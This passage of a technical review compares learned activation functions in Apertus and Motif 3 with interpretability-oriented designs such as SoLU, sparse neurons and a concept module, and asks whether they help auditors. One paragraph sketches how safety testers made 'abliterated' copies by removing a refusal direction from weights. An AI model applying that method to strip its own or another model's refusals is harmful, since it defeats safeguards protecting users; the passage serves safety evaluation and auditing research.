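The 70-billion-parameter model then trained on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs and about 6 million GPU-hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes one serious problem that xIELU caused. With some software versions, PyTorch's compiler failed on the original xIELU code and the model wouldn't run. Engineers at CSCS fixed this by writing a custom kernel, which they later made about 20% faster. A 2% slowdown from xIELU would have used about 120,000 of the 6 million GPU-hours. The true figure is probably lower, because of the kernel and because activation functions take a smaller share of training time in wide models.

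In their retrospective, Hernández-Cano and colleagues call the training extremely stable. The loss had no major spikes, and its only invalid value probably came from a hardware fault. They don't assess xIELU separately, so the run shows that a learned function can work at this size but not that it caused the stability.

The retrospective also reports that, late in training, the team switched to FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Throughput rose by about 26%, but after roughly 300 billion tokens the loss jumped, and they went back to 16 bits. Huang and Schlag had warned that functions like xIELU might need changes to work at low precision. With αₚ at 0.8, xIELU turns an input of 100 into 8,050, where ReLU would output 100, and values that large are hard to store in 8 bits. Nobody has shown that xIELU caused the jump. If it did, the lost speed would be far larger than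 the 2% overhead in the first tests. A developer could check whether xIELU was responsible by training small xIELU and SwiGLU models in FP8.

### Later versions

The institutions released Apertus 1.5, which kept xIELU, on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The new models can process images and audio, but Xu, Turki and colleagues (*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, 2026) left the architecture unchanged and continued training from the original weights. Keeping xIELU is only weak evidence that the team was satisfied with it, because replacing it would have disrupted a finished model.

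The smaller models in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) are slightly better evidence. They are trained to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Apertus but have different widths and depths, so the team had more freedom to choose another activation function, and it still chose xIELU. Support has also grown outside the project, and vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, includes xIELU among its standard activation functions.

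### What the learned numbers show

In Huang and Schlag's test models, both αₚ and αₙ were lower in deeper layers. The curves there bent less, and they concluded that the network uses simpler transformations for higher-level representations. The design did not require this pattern, and all the layers started with the same curve.

A layer with a smaller αₚ can still be as nonlinear as one with a larger αₚ if its pre-activations are larger. For positive inputs, the squared term of xIELU overtakes the linear term at z = 0.5/αₚ, which is 0.625 in a layer where αₚ is 0.8 and 2.5 in a layer where αₚ is 0.2. If the second layer's pre-activations are typically four times as large, its neurons bend their inputs just as much as the first layer's do. To compare the layers, a researcher would have to measure their pre-activations on real text.

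αₙ is easier to compare. The slope at zero is 0.5 and the slope far to the left is 0.5 − αₙ, and the ratio between them doesn't depend on the scale of the inputs or outputs. A lower αₙ therefore does mean a flatter left arm. But this matters only if the layer's pre-activations reach that far to the left, so a researcher would have to measure them here too.

The experiments with xIPReLU are another reason for caution. xIPReLU uses the same formula as xIELU for positive inputs, and its αₙ also made the curve less nonlinear in deeper layers, but Huang and Schlag describe the behaviour of its αₚ as counterintuitive. So the pattern in αₚ may depend on which formula the designer chose for negative inputs, and may be weak evidence of what deep layers need.

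Anyone can download Apertus and check whether its 160 numbers follow the same pattern, but apparently nobody has published the result. A researcher could also test directly whether the deep layers need much nonlinearity by replacing the activation function in a few of them with a linear function and measuring how much worse the model becomes. If they don't need much, a developer might be able to simplify them.

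The two learned numbers would not explain what any single neuron does, because all the neurons in a layer share them. An auditor who saw either number change would know that the layer as a whole had changed, but would still have to find out which neurons were responsible and what they did.

Apertus's neurons are easier to study in one respect, because its layers have no gate. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for examining neurons in gated layers such as SwiGLU. Each of these neurons has two inputs that can be positive or negative, and the four sign combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A neuron in Apertus has a single pre-activation, so there are only two cases to examine. An ungated model with a fixed activation function, such as GELU or ReLU², would have the same advantage.

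### Interpretability research on Apertus

Xu and colleagues write in the Apertus 1.5 report, "We do not claim to understand the internal behavior of the released models". They have started a public platform, Apertus Claritas, for interpretability studies of the models. The studies they describe use post-hoc methods, and none treats the learned numbers as evidence about what the model computes.

Several studies use probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. One probe detects when the 8-billion-parameter model is about to start repeating itself, most reliably from layer 15 onwards. Another study suppressed directions in the model's activity that are linked to particular languages. Suppressing the direction for a widely spoken language worsened translation into a related, less common one, but suppressing the less common language's direction had almost no effect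 on translation into the widely spoken one.

xIELU comes up in these studies as a possible obstacle. Researchers trained probes to detect hallucinations, and the probes failed on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus although the same method worked on Llama 3.1. The reason was that the size of the activations grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After the researchers normalised the activations and fixed some problems with numerical precision, the probe scored 0.90 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The squared half of xIELU can produce very large outputs, so it is a plausible cause, but the two models differ in many other ways.

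This finding led the team to apply weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, to the learned numbers in Apertus 1.5. They found that it helped reduce large activations, but it also makes the numbers harder to interpret. The original xIELU code passes the stored parameters through another function, so a stored value of zero corresponds to an αₚ of 0.69 and an αₙ of 1.19. If Apertus stores them the same way, weight decay pulls every layer towards those two values, whatever data the model trains on. An auditor comparing Apertus 1.0 with 1.5 might then attribute a change in the curves to the new images and audio when weight decay had caused it.

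Safety testing for Apertus 1.5 shows more directly what the curves leave out. To test what their release candidates were capable of, Xu and colleagues made "abliterated" copies, edited to stop refusing harmful requests. The usual way to do this is to find a direction in the model's activity that is linked to refusal and remove it from the weight matrices, which leaves the activation functions unchanged. The original 70-billion-parameter model and its edited copy would then have the same 160 learned numbers, so an auditor who read only the curves couldn't tell which one would refuse a harmful request.

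## PolyNorm and the Motif models

Motif 3, with 314 billion parameters, is the largest language model known to use learned activation functions. The South Korean company Motif Technologies described it in August 2026. Almost every layer of Motif 3 has 384 separate sets of learned coefficients, whereas Apertus has one xIELU curve per layer. The coefficients belong to a function called PolyNorm, which makes each neuron's output depend on its neighbours, so no neuron has a fixed curve of its own.

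### Two ways to tame a polynomial

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Composition Activations*, proposed PolyNorm together with a simpler function, PolyReLU. They hoped that polynomials would help a model capture interactions between inputs, but plain polynomials tend to produce enormous values. PolyReLU applies a cubic polynomial to the output of a ReLU:

PolyReLU(z) = a₀ + a₁r + a₂r² + a₃r³, where r = max(0, z)

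At the start of training, a₀ is 0 and the other coefficients are 1/3. An input of −2 then gives 0, and an input of 2 gives (2 + 4 + 8)/3, or about 4.67. An input of 10 gives 370, so large values remain a problem, especially for formats that store numbers in few bits.

PolyNorm leaves out the ReLU and divides each power by its typical size in the layer. Let z be the list of a layer's d pre-activations for one token. Then

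PolyNorm(z) = a₁·z/RMS(z) + a₂·z²/RMS(z²) + a₃·z³/RMS(z³) + b

The powers apply to each entry separately, and RMS(u) = √((u₁² + … + u_d²)/d) is the root mean square. (The formula in the paper uses the sum of the squares, but the code uses their mean.) Because it divides by these norms, the layer doesn't compute a polynomial, so nobody could multiply the network out into a single formula the way Goyal and colleagues had hoped.

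The mathematical argument for these functions applies only to PolyReLU. Zhuo and colleagues prove that a PolyReLU network can reproduce any ReLU network of the same size, and that the reverse can take more units. The known bound on the network size needed to approximate smooth functions is larger for ReLU by a factor of ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. This advantage for PolyReLU is modest because both bounds grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

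### Tests against fixed functions

Zhuo and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. They used 5,504 neurons in the SwiGLU layers and 8,256 in the layers with other activation functions to keep the models the same size.

| Function | Gated? | Training loss | Average accuracy on six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | no | 2.21 | 57.18% |
| GELU | no | 2.20 | 56.98% |
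| SwiGLU | yes | 2.19 | 57.47% |
| PolyReLU | no | 2.17 | 58.22% |
| PolyNorm | no | 2.17 | 58.68% |

PolyNorm beat SwiGLU on five of the six tasks. Its largest gain was about three points, on easy science questions. The comparison with GELU is cleaner because those two models differ only in the activation function, and PolyNorm's loss was 0.03 lower than GELU's. But Zhuo and colleagues didn't report a version with the coefficients frozen at 1/3, so the benefit could come mostly from the cubic shape or the normalisation rather than from learning the coefficients.

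In this test, PolyReLU reached the same training loss as PolyNorm, and its average accuracy was less than half a point lower. This matters for the safety proposal because a PolyReLU neuron, unlike a PolyNorm neuron, has a fixed curve that a developer can plot.

They also tested PolyNorm in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. This one had 64 experts per layer and used eight at a time, so only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters were active for each token. After training on 200 billion tokens, PolyNorm had a lower validation loss than SwiGLU on all 11 datasets, by 0.02 on average, and did better on eight of nine tasks.

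In dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the loss curves for PolyReLU and PolyNorm stayed below SwiGLU's at four sizes from 110 million to 1.3 billion parameters. These models are too small to show what would happen in a frontier model. xIELU's advantage over SwiGLU halved between 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, and PolyNorm's could also shrink as models grow.

The paper estimates that PolyNorm adds 0.29% to the arithmetic of the feed-forward matrices in a model with a width of 1,024, the same as GELU, while SwiGLU adds 0.15%. During training, PolyNorm needs 384 megabytes per layer to store intermediate values for four sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 320 for GELU and 256 for SwiGLU. Gradient checkpointing, which discards these values and recomputes them later, removes the extra memory but doubles the added arithmetic to 0.59%. These estimates don't measure how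 long the function takes to run.

### From 2.6 billion parameters to 314 billion

Motif Technologies first used PolyNorm in a model with 2.6 billion parameters. The company's *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of five recent changes to the transformer, first separately and then in combination, on models with 0.6, 1.8 and 4.6 billion parameters. The best combination was PolyNorm with a new form of attention. The tests had a fixed budget of 3 × 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on roughly 28 billion tokens. The company didn't publish separate results for PolyNorm, so outsiders can't tell how much it contributed.

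Motif Technologies' *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes a model built from the previous one. The developers doubled the old model's width by copying its weights, so that the larger network at first computed the same function. They then added layers and trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens. PolyNorm suits this method because duplicating every neuron leaves the root mean square unchanged. But replacing PolyNorm would have changed the function the copied network computed, so the decision to keep it is weak evidence of how well it had worked.

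Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a much larger mixture-of-experts model. It has 53 layers, 51 of which contain 384 experts each, plus one shared expert that processes every token. The router picks eight of the 384 for each token, so about 13.2 billion parameters are active at a time. Each expert has its own three coefficients and its own constant b. Motif restricts the coefficients to between 0 and 1, and b to between −0.5 and 0.5.

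The developers used separate coefficients because the router sends different tokens to different experts. Separate coefficients let each expert adapt its nonlinear response to the tokens it receives, which one fixed function would not allow. The developers also expected the normalisation and the limits to prevent extreme values. Their stated reasons for choosing a learned function were performance and stability, not interpretability.

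Only one published comparison bears on this choice. In models with about 10 billion parameters, Motif Technologies compared expert-specific PolyNorm with SwiGLU by the effective rank of the experts' gate matrices. Effective rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values (the strengths with which it acts in different directions) divided by the largest of those squares. Strengths of 2, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, and three equal strengths give 3. PolyNorm had the higher effective rank across the measured layers, so its gates used the available directions more evenly. That may help a model learn, but it isn't a measure of quality. Motif published a loss curve and a 9.2% reduction in training tokens for the model's new attention design, but no such figure for PolyNorm. It also didn't compare separate coefficients with shared ones.

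Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* is competitive with other open models. Its model card lists a score of 74.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, just behind the best of five rivals at 75.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 83.4%, below all five. These scores show that a model of this size can work well with learned activation functions, but they can't show whether PolyNorm helped, because the models differ in many other ways.

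Motif's design also differs from the one that Zhuo and colleagues tested. They put PolyNorm in layers without a gate, but Motif kept the gate. As Sebastian Raschka explains in an article on the function, Motif 3 replaces only the fixed curve on the gate side of a SwiGLU layer:

output = W₃(s·PolyNorm(W₁x) ⊗ W₂x)

Here s is a constant of 0.5. As with SwiGLU, even a fixed curve would therefore describe only one of two factors.

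### The kernels

PolyNorm needs several passes over the data when written as ordinary PyTorch steps, because each power needs its own average. The developers wrote special kernels for every Motif model. They trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model on AMD GPUs with an in-house framework, since existing software had no optimised support for the design. Motif Technologies timed a fused kernel for the 12.7-billion-parameter model on an H200 GPU. The kernel ran the forward pass 30 times faster than plain PyTorch and the backward pass 44 times faster. PyTorch's compiler closed much of that gap, but the hand-written kernel was still 1.5 times faster on the forward pass and 4.8 times faster on the backward pass.

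Giving each expert separate coefficients made the kernel harder to write. The GPU processes the tokens for all its experts in one long buffer, with blank rows between the groups, so the kernel must look up which expert each row belongs to and skip the blanks. *Activation*, the package that contains these kernels, lists timings for a layer with 384 experts on a B200 GPU. The forward pass took 0.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 1.4, compared with 2.1 and 3.7 for compiled PyTorch code.

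These times allow a rough estimate of PolyNorm's share of training time in a full model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the 32,768 tokens in the timing test would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 2.6 seconds if a B200 sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over 51 layers, PolyNorm would take about 0.11 seconds with the hand-written kernel, or 4% of the 2.6 seconds, and about 0.30 seconds with the compiled code, or 11%. SwiGLU would take some of this time too, so PolyNorm with a good kernel probably adds a few per cent at most. Neither report directly compares its speed with SwiGLU's.

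PolyNorm may also have an advantage over xIELU in low-precision training. In an expert with 1,280 neurons, no normalised power can exceed √1,280, or about 36, whereas xIELU's outputs have no upper limit. Unlike the Apertus team, Motif Technologies was able to keep using 8-bit formats. It trained the 12.7-billion-parameter model in FP8 and ran the experts of Motif 3 in a similar format. But PolyNorm didn't prevent all large values. The company added a penalty on extreme feed-forward outputs in Motif 3, but the overall size of the outputs kept growing.

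### A neuron without a curve

Take a layer with two neurons, coefficients of 1/3 and b = 0. Suppose their pre-activations are 2 and 1. The calculation for the first neuron is:

1. The root mean square of 2 and 1 is 1.58, so the first term is 2/1.58 = 1.26.
2. The squares are 4 and 1, with a root mean square of 2.92, so the second term is 4/2.92 = 1.37.
3. The cubes are 8 and 1, with a root mean square of 5.70, so the third term is 8/5.70 = 1.40.
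4. The average of the three terms is 1.35.

Now leave the first neuron at 2 and change the second:

| First pre-activation | Second pre-activation | First neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.35 |

The same input of 2 gives three different outputs. The last row doubles both pre-activations from the second row, but the output is unchanged because PolyNorm depends only on their relative sizes.

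The second neuron also changes the shape of the first neuron's curve. If the second neuron is at 0, the first outputs 1.41 for every positive input, whether 0.1 or 1,000, and −0.47 for every negative one, so its curve is a step. If the second neuron is at 1, the first neuron's output changes gradually as its input rises. An auditor who asked for the first neuron's activation curve would have to specify the second neuron's value.

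A real expert has 1,280 neurons, so most of them have little individual effect on the averages. But the higher powers give great weight to outliers, so one unusually active neuron can change the outputs of more than a thousand others. Suppose every pre-activation is 1 or −1. The three root mean squares are then all 1, and a neuron at 1 outputs 1. If one other neuron rises to 10, the root mean squares become about 1.04, 2.97 and 28. The neuron still at 1 now outputs 0.45, and its cubic term is almost zero.

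The outlier also changes the number of turns in the curve. For these coefficients, the curve rises everywhere without the outlier, but with it the curve falls slightly between inputs of about −4.1 and −2.2. Rescaling can't change the number of turns in an ordinary learned curve, but in a PolyNorm layer that number can differ from one token to the next.

Standard transformers also normalise, but they usually do so before the feed-forward layer, by dividing the token's vector by its root mean square. This affects the pre-activation, but the neuron's output is still a fixed function of it. PolyNorm normalises between the pre-activation and the output, so the output no longer depends on that neuron's pre-activation alone.

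The damage is partly reparable. For any one token, the three root mean squares are just three numbers, N₁, N₂ and N₃, and all the neurons in the expert share the curve

f(z) = (a₁/N₁)z + (a₂/N₂)z² + (a₃/N₃)z³ + b

A researcher could record these numbers while the model runs and draw the exact curve for each token. If the curves were nearly the same for most text, apart from a change of scale, an average curve would summarise them well. If they varied a lot, the coefficients alone would be misleading. This would be easy to measure on Motif 3, whose weights anyone can download under the MIT licence, but nobody seems to have published the result.

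### Could the experts' coefficients help?

Each layer has 384 experts with four learned numbers each, which makes 1,536 by Raschka's count, or 78,336 across the 51 layers. These form 19,584 sets of coefficients, one per expert. A person could read them all in about five and a half hours at one set per second.

Normalisation ruins the individual curves, but it makes the coefficients easier to compare because it removes much of the freedom to rescale that ordinary learned curves have. Doubling all of an expert's incoming weights has no effect, so the coefficients don't have to change to compensate. Each power also has a typical size of 1 before its coefficient multiplies it, so if a₁ is 0.6 and a₂ is 0.3, the linear term is typically twice as large as the squared term. The ratios between coefficients are therefore meaningful, although the overall height still means little, as with other learned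 curves.

The squared term is probably the most informative. It treats positive and negative pre-activations alike, so an expert with a relatively large a₂ has gates that open in response to strong signals of either sign. The linear and cubic terms are harder to separate from each other. When pre-activations have a bell-shaped distribution, the correlation between z and z³ is about 0.77, so training could shift weight from one to the other without changing the output much.

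Suppose a researcher found that 30 experts in one layer had unusually large values of a₂. These values would describe how those experts process their tokens, but not whether the tokens were Korean verbs, legal clauses or attempts to deceive a user. To find that out, the researcher would record which tokens the router sends to each expert, which works equally well in a mixture-of-experts model with a fixed activation function. The coefficients also can't be used to distinguish between the 1,280 neurons within an expert, and the model has about 25 million such neurons.

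To check whether the experts were specialising, Motif's engineers averaged each expert's output over the tokens it received and compared the averages between experts. They treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign that two experts had become redundant. They also tracked how many tokens each expert received and whether its output weights were shrinking. These checks measure behaviour, don't use the coefficients, and would also work with SwiGLU. The engineers claim that separate coefficients promote specialisation, but they didn't publish the coefficients' values or relate them to what the experts do, and apparently nobody else has either.

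*Motif 3 Beta FP8*, a third party's model card for a compressed copy of the beta version, reports a programming error in the default code of the widely used Transformers library. The code gave every expert in a layer the coefficients of expert 0, without any error message. An auditor who read the other experts' coefficients from the model's files would have been studying numbers that the running program ignored.

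Researchers could repeat this mistake on purpose. They could run Motif 3 on ordinary text with the correct coefficients, then with expert 0's coefficients for every expert, and then with the coefficients shuffled among the experts in each layer. If the loss hardly changed, the differences between experts would be mostly noise and there would be little reason to interpret them. If it rose sharply, they could swap coefficients between pairs of experts to find which differences matter, then check whether those experts receive different kinds of text.

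## Other ways to build interpretability in

The developers of Apertus and Motif 3 published no test of whether their learned activation functions make neurons easier to interpret. Other researchers have redesigned the transformer specifically so that people can understand it, and they did test for interpretability. None of their designs uses learned activation functions. A frontier developer willing to make trade-offs for interpretability could choose one of these designs instead, so the case for learned activation functions depends on how they compare with these designs as well as with standard models.

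### SoLU and its hidden features

Researchers at Anthropic tried to make fewer neurons polysemantic by changing the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with SoLU, which multiplies each pre-activation by its softmax:

SoLU(zᵢ) = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The zs are the pre-activations of all the neurons in the layer, and the formula has no learned parameters. As in PolyNorm, each neuron's output depends on the other neurons in the layer, but here the dependence is deliberate. Strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, which should make training more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

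In a layer with eight neurons, if a feature raises one neuron to 4 and leaves the others at 0, that neuron outputs about 3.5. If a feature of the same overall strength raises four neurons to 2 each, they output only 0.44 each. This weaker output should push training away from spreading features across neurons.

With SoLU alone, neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed the performance loss by normalising SoLU's outputs (subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation). They trained models with up to 50 billion parameters this way, and each performed like an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger. Training slowed by less than 1%.

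Three of the researchers rated the interpretability of 600 neurons, 60 from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. They didn't know which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. At the four smaller sizes, about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35% of the ordinary ones. At 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

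SoLU also helped the researchers interpret the earliest layers, where they had made almost no progress before. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

However, the normalisation that restored performance also undid part of SoLU's effect. In the eight-neuron example, it rescales both outputs to the same overall size, so the spread-out feature reaches the next layer at full strength. The raters examined outputs from before the normalisation, where such a feature barely shows. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". One of them sorted about a thousand examples, informally and without blinding, and found that unrelated text activated the neuron weakly, and much more often after normalisation than before. They concluded that SoLU probably makes some features clearer and hides others,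 and that someone who looked only at its outputs could wrongly believe they had seen every feature.

The normalisation also cancels the denominator in SoLU's formula, because all the neurons in a layer share it. The model therefore computes exactly what it would if every neuron applied the fixed curve z·exp(z) before the normalisation. The neurons became easier to interpret because they responded to different features, which plots of their identical curves cannot show.

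A model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the two designs. PolyNorm also normalises after the weighted sums, so it might make Motif 3's neurons somewhat easier to interpret. Researchers could test this with the same kind of rating.

In a later note on the paper, the Anthropic team became more pessimistic about the rating. A neuron's strong activations are poor evidence of what it does when weakly active, especially if the design encourages strong activations to look tidy. The team's next paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied why features share neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the team turned to sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for features in a finished model, and examined weak activations as well as strong ones. The team had originally expected preventing superposition during training to be easier than dealing with it afterwards.

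### Sparse neurons

SoLU only shrinks weak activity. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, removed it completely:

FFN(x) = TopK(ReLU(xW₁))W₂

TopK keeps a layer's K largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and only eight can be active for each token. With so many neurons and so few active at once, each neuron can specialise. The model has just five layers and a width of 256, and it was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

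The researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to test interpretability. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on passages that strongly activated the neuron, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated it. Ten of the 20 did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active at once | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | 256 | no limit | 0.565 |
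| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, same size as the sparse model | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model beat random guessing by 0.366, more than three times the 0.105 margin of the dense model with the same loss. A dense model of the same size as the sparse one had a raw score of 0.667, so the extra neurons explain only a small part of the difference. The test may favour sparse neurons somewhat, because on average they are active for only one token in 1,024. A passage that doesn't activate a given neuron is therefore usually about something else entirely and easy to rule out.

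The test also gives more weight to strong activations, the weakness that worried the Anthropic team. In sample passages, weak activations are harder to interpret for some neurons than for others. One neuron responds to the moral at the end of a story, even at a tenth of its peak activity. Another responds just before a surprise, as in "something strange", but at a tenth of its peak it also responds to ordinary uses of "that" and "it".

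Korznikov and colleagues also tested what the neurons do. Given the text "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat". When they kept only 11 of its roughly 41,000 neurons and set the rest to zero, "eat" retained about 95% of its probability. When they instead removed only those 11, the probability fell to a fifth. In 15 of 16 such examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach 95%, and the median was 12.

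This is stronger evidence than a plausible description because it shows that particular neurons cause a particular output. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left 90% of the probability because other neurons could produce the same output. An auditor who disabled a small set of neurons behind a dangerous behaviour might therefore leave the behaviour almost intact.

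### What sparsity costs

The Sparse Transformer needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense model's loss. Each layer therefore has about 5.7 times as many weights, including attention weights, and simple code would need 5.7 times as much arithmetic for them. Better code could skip the second matrix for neurons that output zero, but it would still have to compute all 8,192 pre-activations to find the largest eight. Inference would then take about three times the dense model's arithmetic. Training could save more because inactive neurons receive no gradients, but GPUs are slow at the scattered memory access this would require.

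Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different numbers of neurons and different limits on how many could be active. A simple formula fits their losses well:

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons divided by the model's width. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide makes up for it. The researchers see this as a way to build larger interpretable models, and point out that mixture-of-experts models already widen their layers 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in compute. But a router like Motif 3's saves compute by choosing experts before calculating their neurons' activations, while the Sparse Transformer has to calculate activations before it can choose among them.

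The formula also can't predict the trade-off for a frontier model, because all 35 models had the same depth and width and were trained on the same children's stories. A model that handles law, chemistry and programming would probably need far more than eight active neurons per token, but these experiments don't show how many.

Researchers at OpenAI, led by Leo Gao, made the weights sparse instead. Most weights in their weight-sparse transformers (2025) are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and a person can trace the small circuits that carry out a task. Sparse activity doesn't reduce the number of connections, so a neuron in the Sparse Transformer still has 256 incoming weights.

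The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that their models are very inefficient to train and run. This is because GPUs have trouble skipping scattered zeros efficiently. If a matrix has a million entries and only 10,000 are nonzero, ordinary GPU code still performs a million multiplications, a hundred times as many as a small dense matrix with 10,000 weights would need. Special code can skip some of the zeros, but not efficiently when they are scattered. Learned activation functions require far less computation than this kind of sparsity.

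### Units that combine two conditions

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) gave each feed-forward unit a simple logical form. A unit takes two numbers, A and B, which a sigmoid function keeps between 0 and 1. It outputs either A·B, meaning "A and B", or A·(1 − B), meaning "A and not B". A Kolmogorov-Arnold network needed two parabolas to detect the combination of a password request and an unmonitored conversation. One of these logical units could detect it alone if A and B stood for those two features.

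A number near 0.5 would be hard to interpret, so Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v) on each value v, which is zero only when v is exactly 0 or 1. This backfired. Averaged over many tokens, the penalty equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the average value. A useful detector that is 1 for half the tokens and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. But a unit stuck at 1 has a penalty of zero too, and training often settled for that. These units looked perfectly decisive and carried no information. Oskin solved the problem by requiring each value to vary by a minimum amount.

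By Oskin's own measurements, 78% of the feed-forward inputs A and B in the resulting model were both decisive and dependent on context. The model's quality matched a conventional model's. But a decisive unit can still respond to several unrelated things, and only about half of these detectors produced an output matching a recognisable category of words. Like SoLU's hidden features, the stuck units show that training can satisfy a measure of interpretability without making the model easier to understand. A developer who penalised complicated activation curves would have to watch for the same problem, because the simplest curve is a flat line.

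### Steerling and its concept module

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a different approach at the company Guide Labs. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in blocks of 64 hidden tokens in any order. Its neurons are ordinary ones. The new part is a concept module between the last transformer layer and the output, which works as follows:

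1. The transformer produces a vector h for each token, as usual.
2. A small network estimates how strongly each of about 33,000 labelled concepts is present. Each concept has its own vector, and the module adds these up in proportion to the estimates.
3. Another small network does the same for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, which have no fixed meaning before training.
4. Whatever is left of h becomes the residual.
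5. The output matrix turns the sum of the three parts into a score for every possible token.

The last step is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to a score. For instance, if the word "goal" has a score of 9, the concept of football might account for 5, other labelled concepts for 1, unlabelled ones for 2 and the residual for 1.

The three parts always add up exactly to the original h, because the residual is whatever the concepts leave over. The exact sum is therefore little evidence by itself that the concepts are meaningful. If the labelled concepts were random vectors, the residual would make up the difference and the score for "goal" would still be 9. The parts have to get their meaning from training, which rewards correct concept estimates and randomly removes the residual some of the time so that the model can't depend on it too much.

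The team created the labels by using AI models to tag 44 million passages, merging the tags into a library of concepts, and training a smaller model to label the rest of the text. To check whether the concept names made sense to people, the team showed annotators words associated with a concept and asked them to rate possible names for it from 1 to 5, without telling them where the names came from. The library's names scored 3.98 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. This test supports the names, but it doesn't show that Steerling uses each concept in the way its name suggests.

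### The price of concepts

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. In a frontier model with the same concept library, its share would fall below 1%. A larger library would raise that share, because the module grows in proportion to the number of concepts. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, but with this design, a million labelled concepts would need more parameters than all of Steerling has now.

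Labelling the training text takes extra compute too. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2.4% of the compute used to train Steerling. This share would also be smaller for a larger model, because labelling takes the same compute per token regardless of the size of the model being trained.

The effect on quality is harder to determine. Madsen and colleagues trained small autoregressive and diffusion models, with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the module shifts the exponents of the models' scaling formulas by a small, fixed amount. For autoregressive models, the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.060) without the module and C^(−0.070) with it, where C is the training compute. Taken literally, this means that models with the module improve faster as they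 grow.

They suspect that the steeper slope is partly an artefact. In a model with 10 million parameters, the concept module accounts for about 89% of them, which handicaps the smallest models and makes later progress look faster. The results are encouraging because the penalty didn't grow in the range they tested. But a developer can't work out directly from a shift in exponents how much extra compute a large model would need to match a standard one.

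The benchmark results also don't show how the concept module affects performance. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven tests, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. After instruction tuning, the gap widened, with Steerling scoring 33.6% against an average of 45.4% for five models. The concept module may have little to do with these gaps, since the team traced several of Steerling's weaknesses to other causes, including a training schedule that hid too many tokens and a shortage of mathematics and code. Measuring the module's effect would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without it.

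### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues defined four measures of interpretability, and all four improved with compute in their small models. One measures whether the module detects the right concepts. The other three appear below for Steerling at successive stages of training:

| Measure | After pre-training | After further training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
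| Share of output scores that comes from concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concept names and the words they promote (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The claim that larger models become easier to understand depends heavily on these definitions. Training directly rewards detecting concepts, keeping the residual small and keeping overlap low, so it isn't surprising that a larger model does better on those measures. Only the match between names and words had no training objective of its own, and an AI judge scored it. The trained measures can still get worse, as overlap did during instruction tuning.

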